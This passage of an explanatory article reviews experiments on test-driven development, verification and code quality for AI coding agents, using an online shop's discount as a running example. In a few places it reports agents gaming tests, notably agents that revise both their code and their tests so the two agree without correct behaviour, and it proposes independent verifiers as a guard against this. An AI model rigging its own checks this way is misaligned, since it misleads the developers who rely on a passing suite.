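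#### A larger comparison with hidden tests

In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu ran a much larger comparison in September 2026, using Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had to implement Zstd, a format for compressed files, in Rust. The agents received the official specification but had no internet access and never saw the tests, according to Luu's earlier post about the same task.

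Luu compared 26 versions of the prompt. One added an instruction to use test-driven development, one added nothing, and most of the others named a different technique or testing tool. Luu ran each version 80 times at each of two levels of reasoning effort and measured the share of programs that passed every hidden test.

The TDD prompt did poorly, while the prompt with no additions did well above average. Luu had predicted that TDD would underperform, though with only 55% confidence. A popular testing skill that asks for TDD also did poorly when agents tried to follow it. No prompt was much better than the rest, but at the higher effort level the better ones tended to involve fuzzing (feeding a program many random inputs) or property-based testing (checking that a general rule holds for many generated inputs).

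This is better evidence than a ranking by another model, because the programs were scored with hidden tests and the sample was larger. But Luu found that the agents had mostly applied the named techniques superficially, often writing their usual tests inside a different framework. The experiment therefore shows that adding "Use test-driven development" to a prompt didn't help, but it is much weaker evidence about what careful TDD would have achieved.

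It also covers only one task, so a single quirk can decide the result. In Luu's earlier comparison of programming languages on Zstd, 36 of the 40 programs written in Clojure at medium effort failed tests because of the same mistake in converting bytes. Such quirks matter more when a program must pass every test, because one missed case counts as a complete failure. Chance also affects the results. If two prompts each succeeded about half the time, 80 runs of each would leave a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points on the difference between them. Luu warns readers not to draw strong conclusions from the order in which the prompts finished.

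Zstd also has a long, exact specification, which leaves much less ambiguity to discover than a request such as "give large orders 10 percent off" does. Writing a test first for that request may reveal that nobody has said which orders are large.

### Why TDD uses so many tokens

Böckeler recorded the average number of tokens per run in *TDD inside the agent loop*:

| Program | Without TDD | With TDD | Ratio |
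|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment codes | 120,000 | 1,018,000 | 8.5 |
| Report generator | 736,000 | 2,181,000 | 3.0 |
| Loyalty points | 254,000 | 1,239,000 | 4.9 |

These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in price. The model processes the whole conversation so far each time an agent takes a turn, such as editing a file or running a test, and the totals count all of it again. On the loyalty system, agents with and without TDD both averaged about 20,000 tokens per turn, but the TDD agents took 63 and 67 turns, while the others took 11 and 14.

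Most of that repeated text comes from a cache, which lets the model's provider reuse earlier processing and charge less. Böckeler didn't record how many tokens came from the cache, so nobody can calculate the true price ratio from her data. She still concludes that TDD reliably cost several times more. TDD presumably also took longer, since the agents went through about five times as many turns.

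The extra token use seems to come from the small steps, not the test-first order. On the report generator, the two agents that wrote their tests first without working in small steps used about 268,000 and 620,000 tokens, while the two that weren't told to write tests first used about 703,000 and 770,000. Two runs are too few to show that test-first work saves tokens, but they suggest that a team can write tests before code without dozens of extra turns.

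### When TDD instructions led to more broken tests

In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) measured successful fixes and regressions on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model, compressed to run on consumer hardware. They ran it with a default prompt, with added instructions to write tests first, and with those instructions plus a map of the project's tests.

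The map is a text file that lists the tests likely to depend on each source file. A program builds it beforehand by analysing file names, function calls, and imports. After changing a file, the agent looks it up in the map and runs the tests listed for it.

| | Default prompt | TDD instructions | TDD instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, out of 100 | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Changes submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
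| Working tests that the changes broke | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Changes that broke at least one test | 26 | 25 | 25 |

The TDD instructions didn't help the agent solve more tasks, and the share of broken tests rose by more than half. Adding the map reduced that share to less than a third of the original figure. However, the share of changes that broke something hardly changed, at 26 of 86 (30%) with the default prompt and 25 of 74 (34%) with the map.

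The two measures give different results because one counts broken tests and the other counts harmful changes. With the map, the agent made harmful changes just as often, but each broke about six tests on average, compared with about 22 with the default prompt. If a team's build server rejects every change that breaks a test, the map would not have reduced rejections much, although the rejected changes might have been easier to repair.

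A few very bad changes also account for nearly all of the difference in broken tests. In Alonso and colleagues' list of the worst cases, four changes broke 683 of the 799 tests under the TDD instructions, and two broke 402 of the 562 under the default prompt. Without those changes, the totals are 116 for the TDD instructions, 160 for the default prompt and 155 for the map. With the map, the agent submitted nothing on the four tasks where the TDD-instructed agent had broken the most tests, which may have been sensible caution but left those tasks unsolved.

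Alonso and colleagues suggest that the TDD instructions took up space this small model needed for information about the project and encouraged it to attempt bigger changes. Their results only partly support the first idea, since a 119-line TDD prompt and a 49-line default prompt led to the same 31% success rate. They ran no significance tests, and they say that TDD instructions may not hurt the performance of stronger models.

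In a smaller follow-up with 25 tasks, a different model solved six without the map and eight with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling an agent which existing tests to run still makes sense when a project's full suite takes hours, but a project as small as the shop doesn't need it.

### Two TDD skills whose effects nearly vanished

In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether installing a ready-made skill, such as one for TDD, helps agents solve more tasks. They gave agents the same tasks with and without a relevant skill. They wrote requirements for each task and had a model turn them into tests, which determined whether the agent had succeeded.

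The first version of the paper, from March, covered 49 skills in Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5. A skill called `tdd-workflow` raised the success rate from 21.4% to 28.6% on 14 tasks, while `springboot-tdd` (for a Java web framework) lowered it from 80% to 70% on ten. Each difference is a single task. `tdd-workflow` increased token use by 79%, and `springboot-tdd` reduced it by 37%.

Han, Zhang and colleagues suggested that `tdd-workflow` produced its apparent gain by serving as a checklist that reminded the agent of unusual cases. They blamed losses like that of `springboot-tdd` on skills that cover a whole subject when the task needs only a small part of it. Both explanations are reasonable in general, but a difference of one task is too small to need an explanation.

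A revised version from the autumn replaced these figures with results for 98 skills and four combinations of agent and model. On average, `tdd-workflow` now raised success by 2.1 percentage points, but with Haiku 4.5, the model that had seemed to benefit in March, it lowered success by 3.4 points. `springboot-tdd` lowered success by 4.0 points on average, almost entirely because of one combination, where success fell by 15.7 points. Success barely changed in the other three. Neither average effect was statistically significant.

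The agents also decided for themselves whether to use the skill, because the task never mentioned it. A result near zero could mean that TDD didn't help or that the agents made little use of the instructions.

Liang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to get around this problem by training a small add-on to Qwen3.6-27B on examples of the `tdd-workflow` skill in use, instead of giving the model the skill's text. Of ten tasks, the model solved one with no skill, one with the text, and four with the add-on. This fits the theory that models don't follow TDD well because they have seen few examples of it. But the three extra tasks could also be luck, and the researchers didn't check whether the trained model wrote a failing test first.

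### Separating the order from everything that comes with it

An agent told to follow TDD may write more tests, write them earlier, run them more often, and spend longer on the task. If its code improves, any of these could be the reason. Liang and colleagues make a similar point about comparisons of agents with and without tests, where the tests may also help the agent choose between several attempts.

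#### Having tests at all

On single bug fixes, writing new tests seems to make little immediate difference. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* compared models that were free to choose whether to write tests. On 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, GPT-5.2 created test files in only 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% of its attempts and solved 63.4%.

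Those two models differ in many other ways, so the study's comparison of prompts, mentioned earlier, is more useful. It found no significant effect on success. The number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, even though agents started or stopped writing test files as requested on 37% to 93% of tasks, depending on the model.

These findings don't show that tests are worthless, since all the agents could still run the code and the project's existing tests. Many of the new test files contained more print statements than assertions, apparently because the agents were using them to explore how the code behaved. The study ended when the agent submitted its fix, and none of these experiments ran long enough to measure how well the tests catch later regressions.

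#### Thinking, running and revising

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TDD-Agent*, came closest to measuring the parts separately. They first tested GPT-5-mini on 224 programming-contest problems with a single prompt, without letting the model run and repair its code. It solved 53.1% of the problems when it had to answer directly and 67.4% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. A prompt that asked it to write tests before the program raised this to 70.0%. Removing only the instruction to write tests lowered the figure to 68.4%.

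Extra reasoning of any kind accounted for most of the improvement, and writing tests added less than two points. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder-30B gained even less from the tests, at 0.6 and 1.0 points. GPT-5-mini was also running at its minimum reasoning setting, so writing tests may have prompted some reasoning that a model at a higher setting would do anyway.

The second experiment used 455 functions from eight open-source Python projects. The researchers removed each function, had an agent write it again without seeing the project's tests, and then used those tests to check the new function. The full system, also called TDD-Agent, writes tests, writes the function, runs the tests, and then revises either or both for up to ten rounds. The table shows the percentage of functions that passed the project's tests for the full system and four reduced versions.

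| What the agent did | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the function once, without tests | 68.4 | 73.6 | 53.0 |
| Wrote tests, then wrote the function once | 69.9 | 76.5 | 54.5 |
| Wrote no tests, but reviewed and revised the function | 72.1 | 81.5 | 54.1 |
| Wrote tests first, then revised only the function | 70.1 | 79.6 | 57.4 |
| Wrote tests first, then revised the function and the tests | 78.2 | 90.8 | 59.3 |

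Writing tests first without being able to revise anything added between 1.5 and 2.9 points. For two of the three models, letting the agent review its own function without any tests added more. The large improvement appeared only when the agent could run its tests and correct both the tests and the function.

The results can't show that the order mattered, because no agent in this experiment wrote the function first, then the tests, and then revised both. An agent that worked in that order and revised for ten rounds might have done just as well.

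Yu and colleagues instead emphasise that TDD-Agent beat mini-SWE-agent, a simple general-purpose coding agent, by 17 points with GPT-5-mini and by about 6.5 points with each of the other models. With GPT-5-mini, even the version of their system that wrote no tests beat mini-SWE-agent by seven points. Part of the 17-point lead therefore came from something other than writing tests, perhaps the tools that the system gives the model for searching and reading a project.

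TDD-Agent processed only 3% to 34% more input tokens than mini-SWE-agent, depending on the model. It writes its tests in a batch at the start, so it avoids the long series of small steps that made TDD expensive in Böckeler's trials.

The table also shows that agents that couldn't revise their tests scored between 2 and 11 points lower. But nobody had approved these tests, and locking them preserved the agents' mistakes. A test that the shop's manager has checked is less likely to contain a mistake, so locking it carries less risk.

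Letting the agent revise both its code and its tests has a weakness too, because the agent can make the two agree without getting the behaviour right. In most of the remaining failures, the finished function passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's.

A proper experiment on the order would give two groups of agents the same request, the same token limit and the same freedom to run and revise their work. One group would write its tests before the code and the other after it. Two more groups would do the same, but with a person approving the tests' expected answers. Comparing the four groups would show whether the order matters, whether approval matters, and whether approval works better before any code exists.

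### Whether small steps are only for people

Tornhill (2026), in *Practices I Abandoned with Agents*, gives a reason to expect results like these. He had used TDD by default for 25 years and used to teach it. He valued it mainly for helping him design software and know at each point which parts worked. On one project with a four-week deadline, he used TDD to build a connection to a radar station, and it worked as soon as his colleagues installed it at the customer's site.

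He began working with agents in September 2025 and at first used the same small steps, treating each passing test as a sign of progress. This worked, but he saw little benefit except perhaps faster coding, and coding speed had never limited him. He concluded that the small steps suited the way people think, and that forcing an agent to follow them gave up much of what agents are good at.

Tornhill had already reached a similar conclusion about some of his own work. Clojure lets a programmer see the result of a piece of code immediately, so for new and experimental code he tried things out first and turned the results into tests afterwards. In his view, TDD works partly because it imitates that quick feedback in languages that don't provide it. By the same reasoning, an agent that can write and test a whole module within minutes has less need for a test every few lines.

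This is one developer's experience, without measurements, but the experiments are consistent with it. In Böckeler's trials, working in small steps took extra turns and had no obvious benefit for the agents. In her wider experience, agents are fairly good at working out why a test fails even after a large change, which removes one of the main reasons people work in small steps. She has stopped telling her agents to write tests first, and she uses mutation testing to check the tests they produce. Willison still recommends red/green TDD, also without measurements.

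The best reply to Tornhill is that small pieces help the person who approves each test, even if they don't help the agent. The experiments couldn't detect this benefit because they had no human reviewer. If every agent in such a trial misread the discount, the agents that followed TDD would write a test that expects the wrong price, and their code would charge the same wrong price as the other agents' code.

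This reply explains why the experiments don't count against human approval, but it isn't evidence that approval works. The closest evidence is the TiCoder study described earlier, but its participants chose among finished programs rather than directing an agent that hadn't written any code.

A person could also approve the expected answers after the agent has written the code, provided they read the tests first. This would waste little work on a function as short as `discounted_total`, which the agent can rewrite in seconds. The order matters more when a misunderstanding would spread through a large feature before anyone noticed it. Writing the tests first may also make them better, because models in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues detected fewer faults when they had already seen the faulty code.

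Newer models could change the results in either direction. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Luu used, is the most recent model named in these comparisons, and stronger ones are already available. A stronger model might carry out TDD properly where GPT-5.6 Sol did so only superficially. It might also make so few mistakes that TDD has little left to correct, and Luu thinks agents may soon write correct code without any testing. In either case, the model could still misinterpret a request if it hasn't been given the information it needs, such as the shop's pricing policy.

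## What a passing suite leaves unchecked

Even if the agent hasn't gamed the tests, every test checks for the right answer, and the shop's whole suite passes, the discount could still be wrong for an order the tests don't cover, or differ from what the manager meant. The code might also let one customer read another's orders, fail when two people check out at the same time, slow down as the shop grows, or be so tangled that the next change takes a week.

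### What maintainers refuse

In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often such problems remain. It asked four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from five models, and 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or asked for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

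The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for that strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Some patches had errors in behaviour that the tests missed: they didn't properly fix the reported problem, or they broke other code. Others worked but fell short of the project's standards for code quality.

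The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better. The result is still a good reason to keep the second approval in each cycle, where a person reads the finished change.

#### Tests that reject correct code

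The benchmark's tests can also reject correct code. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the audited tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test for the code checker pylint imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour the description left out. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

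The 59.4% applies to hard tasks and would probably be much lower for the whole benchmark. Even so, it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, even though three experts had checked each one in 2024 to screen out such faults. A pass can also be misleading, because some of the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included information from the release notes that named a parameter the tests required. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

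METR's overall rates assume that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit makes that assumption less likely to hold, but the finding about patches that passed doesn't depend on it. For a team writing its own tests, the lesson from pylint is that the tests should call only functions named in the request or an agreed design. Otherwise the agent may have to copy an arbitrary detail to pass.

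### Behaviour nobody thought to test

The shop's approved tests check one order at a time, and each specifies the right price. But an order of 95 costs 95, while an order of 105 costs 94.50, so a customer can pay less by adding an item for 10. The code does what the manager asked. The manager might accept this, or might prefer to discount only the part of an order above 100, but nobody has raised the question.

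A property-based test can reveal such cases. This one checks, on 300 random orders, that adding an item for 10 never lowers the price:

```python
from random import randint
from discount import discounted_total

def test_adding_an_item_never_lowers_the_price():
    for _ in range(300):
        total = randint(1, 50_000) / 100
        assert discounted_total(total + 10) >= discounted_total(total)
```

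The test draws order totals between 0.01 and 500.00. Totals between 90 and 100, about 2% of that range, break the rule, so the chance that 300 draws all miss the problem is 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. The developer didn't need to suspect a problem near 100, but someone had to think of the rule, which is often easier than thinking of an order that breaks it.

#### What 300 passes tell you

Now suppose the developer tests a rule that does hold, such as that nobody pays more than the order total, and 300 random orders all pass. If the function broke the rule for 1% of such orders, it would pass 300 times in a row about 4.9% of the time. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of inputs approximates this limit, so 3,000 passes would lower it to 0.1%.

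A few hand-picked orders give no such limit, because nobody drew them at random. Even four random orders would be weak evidence, since a function that is wrong on half of all orders would pass all four about 6% of the time.

The limit applies only to the rule tested and to inputs drawn in the same way. Only one of the 50,000 possible totals is exactly 100.00. If the agent had written "more than 100" by mistake, only that total would get the wrong price, and 300 random orders would have a 0.6% chance of including it. Real customers will place orders of exactly 100 far more often than random sampling would produce them, especially once they hear about the discount. The developer should therefore keep the hand-picked boundary test and add the random ones to it.

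Property-based testing libraries, such as Hypothesis for Python, deliberately try awkward values and reduce a failure to a simple example. Trying awkward values usually finds more bugs than using plain random numbers, but the inputs are no longer an independent random sample, so the calculation with 3 doesn't strictly apply.

#### Comparing the old code with the new

When an agent refactors code, the test suite is usually the only automatic check that the behaviour hasn't changed. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) measured how much such suites miss. They asked six models to simplify or speed up short Python programs, and to return the code unchanged if they couldn't do so safely. They then compared the old and new versions by differential fuzzing, which runs both on the same generated inputs and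 reports any difference in output. They used 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each longer program.

Of the 3,538 rewritten programs that Dristi and Dwyer could compare with the originals, 933 gave a different answer for at least one input. The share that differed ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. The existing tests passed for 202 of the 933, or about 22%. More tests made little difference, since the benchmark with about 21 tests per program missed the same share as the one with three. Dristi and Dwyer suspect many of the extra tests exercised the same paths through the code.

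All six models are old. A current model would probably change behaviour less often, but its changes might be subtler and harder for tests to catch.

Differential fuzzing suits refactoring because the old program supplies the expected answers. *DIFUZZI* (2026) presents a public tool that automates the comparison and needs no existing tests. The comparison can also help with a new feature if part of the old behaviour should stay the same. The shop could run its old and new checkouts on thousands of random orders below 100, where the discount should change nothing. But the old program can't show what the price above 100 should be, and any bug it already had will look correct.

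### A request that everyone misread

Suppose a customer has an order of 110 and a voucher for 15. The agent takes 10 percent off first and then subtracts the voucher, so the customer pays 84. The developer finds this sensible and approves a test that expects 84. But the manager meant the discount only for customers who spend 100 or more after the voucher is subtracted. This customer spends 95 and should not get the discount.

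The test and the code agree, but both are wrong. Testing thousands of random orders wouldn't reveal the error, because the developer would base the rule for checking them on the same misunderstanding.

An independent acceptance test has a better chance of catching a misinterpreted request, because it checks the finished feature from the user's point of view and its expected results come from someone who didn't help to interpret the request. The manager can supply those results without writing code. For example, the developer could pick ten recent orders from the shop's records and ask the manager what each customer should pay under the new rule, before showing the manager any of the agent's answers. Real orders are useful because they contain combinations of vouchers, refunds and gift wrapping that nobody put on the list.

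### Security

Most tests check that a feature works for someone who uses it as intended. Suppose an online shop shows order 1042 at an address ending in `/orders/1042`, and the tests log in as the customer who placed it. If the code never checks who is logged in, the tests still pass, but anyone can read other people's orders by changing the number.

A test for this is easy to write once someone has thought of it. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) studied whether models write better code when they see security tests first. They used 31 small Python tasks from three benchmarks and split the tests into visible and hidden ones. A program succeeded only if it passed all the hidden tests for both function and security. Scoring security alone would reward a program that does nothing, because a missing feature can't be attacked.

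Showing DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the visible tests before it wrote the code raised its success rate from 52.7% to 81.8% on the SALLM benchmark but lowered it from 89.1% to 81.8% on CodeGuard+. Across nine combinations of benchmark and model, showing the tests raised the success rate in seven and lowered it in two, with an average gain of 19.3 percentage points.

The fall on CodeGuard+ was only four programs out of 55, and none of the study's main comparisons was statistically significant, so the fall could easily be due to chance. Liang and colleagues also suggest that tests may make a model focus on particular values instead of the written requirement. The larger gains make security tests worth including, but they may not always help.

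Models wrote programs with access to all the visible security tests. Of the 389 programs that passed every visible test, 73 (18.8%) failed a hidden test. One program, which was supposed to accept only certain web addresses, passed its visible tests but failed hidden ones, including some for addresses with text before an @ sign. A browser treats `https://shop.example@attacker.example` as an address at `attacker.example`, although it looks like the shop's.

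More rounds of revision don't solve this, because the agent has no visible failure to fix. On CodeGuard+, all 55 programs that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote with access to the visible tests passed them, so a system that returned failures to the model had nothing to return. Ten of the programs still failed hidden tests.

General advice to write secure code is also unreliable. In the same study, a security reminder raised one Qwen model's success rate from 28.9% to 44.4% but lowered another's from 22.2% to 11.1%. Naming specific weaknesses seems to work better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote correct and secure code 56.1% of the time, and 68.6% when the prompt named the weaknesses the tests would check for. Developers don't get that list in ordinary work, but a separate agent can draft one security test from the specification before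 any code exists, as in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026).

For code that handles payments or personal data, a person with security experience should also review the design and the change. The reviewer would ask who is allowed to see an order. Fuzzing can find malformed inputs that crash a program, but it can miss an access error because the order page doesn't crash when it shows a customer's order to a stranger.

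### Timing and scale

Tests usually run one after another, so they can miss bugs that appear only when customers check out at the same time. For example, a checkout might confirm that a single-use voucher is unused and later mark it as used. If two requests with the same voucher arrive at the same moment, both may pass the check before either marks the voucher, and the customer gets the discount twice.

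When two requests try to redeem the same voucher, each checks that it is unused and then marks it used. These steps can interleave in six ways, and four of them let both requests redeem the voucher. A test that waits for the first request to finish before sending the second covers only an order that works. Sending hundreds of requests at once may expose the fault, but a pass is weak evidence because the faulty timing may not have occurred. A model checker, a tool that explores every possible order of events in a simplified description of the program, can examine all six. The usual fix is to have the database check and mark the voucher in a single step.

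Performance problems are easier to reproduce. Suppose an agent writes a function that looks for duplicate orders by comparing every pair. It makes 45 comparisons on the ten orders in a test and finishes at once, but on 100,000 orders it makes about 5 billion and may run for hours. A test with a realistic amount of data and a time limit will catch this if somebody knows how many orders the shop expects and how long the search is allowed to take.

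### Code that gets harder to change

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) used 36 problems, with 196 stages in total, to study what happens to a program when an agent keeps extending it. At each stage, the agent received a new requirement and its own earlier code, but never saw the tests. Over eight stages, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function of a program for managing shared resources from 38 lines to 240. It wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options, when one shared helper function would have been enough.

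The researchers measured this kind of decline with a metric they call structural erosion. They score each function by multiplying its complexity (the number of independent paths through it) by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total score that comes from functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines scores 200. If the rest of the program is four functions with 5 paths and 16 lines each, they score 20 apiece, and erosion is 200 out of 280, or 71%.

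Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts and in 53% of 473 human-written Python projects. It averaged 0.68 for agents and 0.34 for the human projects. Comparing how fast erosion rose is less fair, because each stage of an agent's attempt adds a whole feature, while a human commit may change a few lines.

Agents told to avoid bloated code started with cleaner code, but its quality mostly still declined as they worked. With that instruction, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which its program passed every test so far also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Newer models have hardly improved that share. The current results page for Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* lists GPT-6 Astra at 16.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 14.3%. GPT-6 Astra writes much less redundant code than GPT-5.5 did, but its erosion score is no lower.

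#### Whether untidy code slows the next agent

Untidy code may matter less to the next agent than these scores suggest. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 sequences of three changes from real projects. For the second and third changes, an agent did the same task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier work and once from its own. Over 1,996 such pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code.

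The loss came mainly from earlier mistakes. In 68% of cases, the agent's own code already failed tests from an earlier change, and agents got all the tests to pass in only 1.9% of those cases. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, agents did about as well with it as with the developers' code.

The agents in this study never saw the tests for earlier changes. In a test-driven workflow, those tests stay in the suite and the agent runs them every cycle, so it would discover such failures immediately. This is one of the best reasons to keep approved tests, even if writing them first makes little difference to each new piece of code.

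The sequences were short, however, and the developers' changes typically affected 17 lines. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer tasks, which spanned an average of 71 human commits. Most of the 20 models broke at least one working test in more than three quarters of the tasks, though two Claude Opus models did so in fewer than half.

Pan and colleagues also measured only how well another agent coped, and a person may find a 240-line function much harder. Automatic style checks won't reliably catch the problem. In Chen and colleagues' study, 15 of the 20 models wrote code that scored better than the human version on a common style checker, but all 20 scored worse on a maintainability index. A team can limit the complexity of each function and have a person review any change that exceeds the limit.

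### Choosing further checks

Each of these checks needs something that the test suite doesn't contain, and none covers everything:

| Check | Most useful for | What someone must supply | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based testing | Untried inputs | A rule that should always hold | Rare inputs, and rules nobody wrote |
| Fuzzing | Crashes and malformed input | A way to run the program safely, many times | Wrong answers that look normal |
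| Comparison with a reference program | Refactoring and rewrites | An older or simpler program to trust | Mistakes that both programs make |
| Security review | Attacks and access rights | A person who knows how attackers work | Subtle flaws in a large change |
| Independent acceptance tests | Misunderstood requests | Expected results from someone who knows the purpose | Cases that person didn't consider |
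| Formal proof | Rules that must never fail | An exact statement of the rule and of the program's surroundings | Anything outside that statement |

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that covers every possible input. For the discount, it could show that no customer ever pays more than the order total, whereas testing 300 random orders can only put a limit on how often a customer does. But if the rule is wrong, proving that the code follows it doesn't help, so the misunderstanding over vouchers would remain. A proof about prices also doesn't show that the checkout is fast or that two requests can't use the same voucher. Proof makes most sense for a small, critical piece of code whose rule is easy to state.

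For most changes to the shop, the developer could add one or two property-based tests and ask the manager about a few real orders. The order page needs a security review more than the discount does, because a mistake on that page could expose customers' data.

### When the evidence is independent

If the building agent chooses and runs all of these checks itself, it may leave the same things out of each one. Sion and April, whose experiment with a separate testing agent appeared earlier, set out conditions for treating results as independent evidence for a release:

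- The builder's own tests don't count as sufficient evidence.
- The verifier writes its first tests from the specification, before it sees the code.
- The builder never sees the verifier's tests. It gets only an input that fails, what the program did, and the requirement it broke.
- The verifier reports faults but doesn't repair them, because it would then be judging its own work.
- The builder's system can't start, configure or stop the verifier, and the verifier gains nothing from a pass.

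The shop's approved tests only partly meet these conditions. A person settled the expected prices, so the tests don't depend solely on the agent's interpretation. But the agent proposed most of the cases and saw every test while it wrote the code. The manager's prices for ten real orders would be a more independent check, as long as the agent doesn't see them.

Sion and April also want the final report to list what nobody verified. In their example, a payment service has passed some checks, and the report lists simultaneous retries on several servers as untested. A person then decides whether to release the service. This is more useful than a single pass-or-fail result, but their experiment tested only the separate verifier and produced no such reports.

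The checking system can also be faulty. After their experiment, Sion and April found that their own test runner had run every test without arguments. Tests that needed arguments therefore failed on every program, including correct ones, and accounted for 282 of the 323 tests counted as invalid. In one run, the building agent had correctly identified the error and left its code alone. Before relying on a new check, a team should run it on a program known to be correct and on one with a known fault, and confirm that only the correct program passes.
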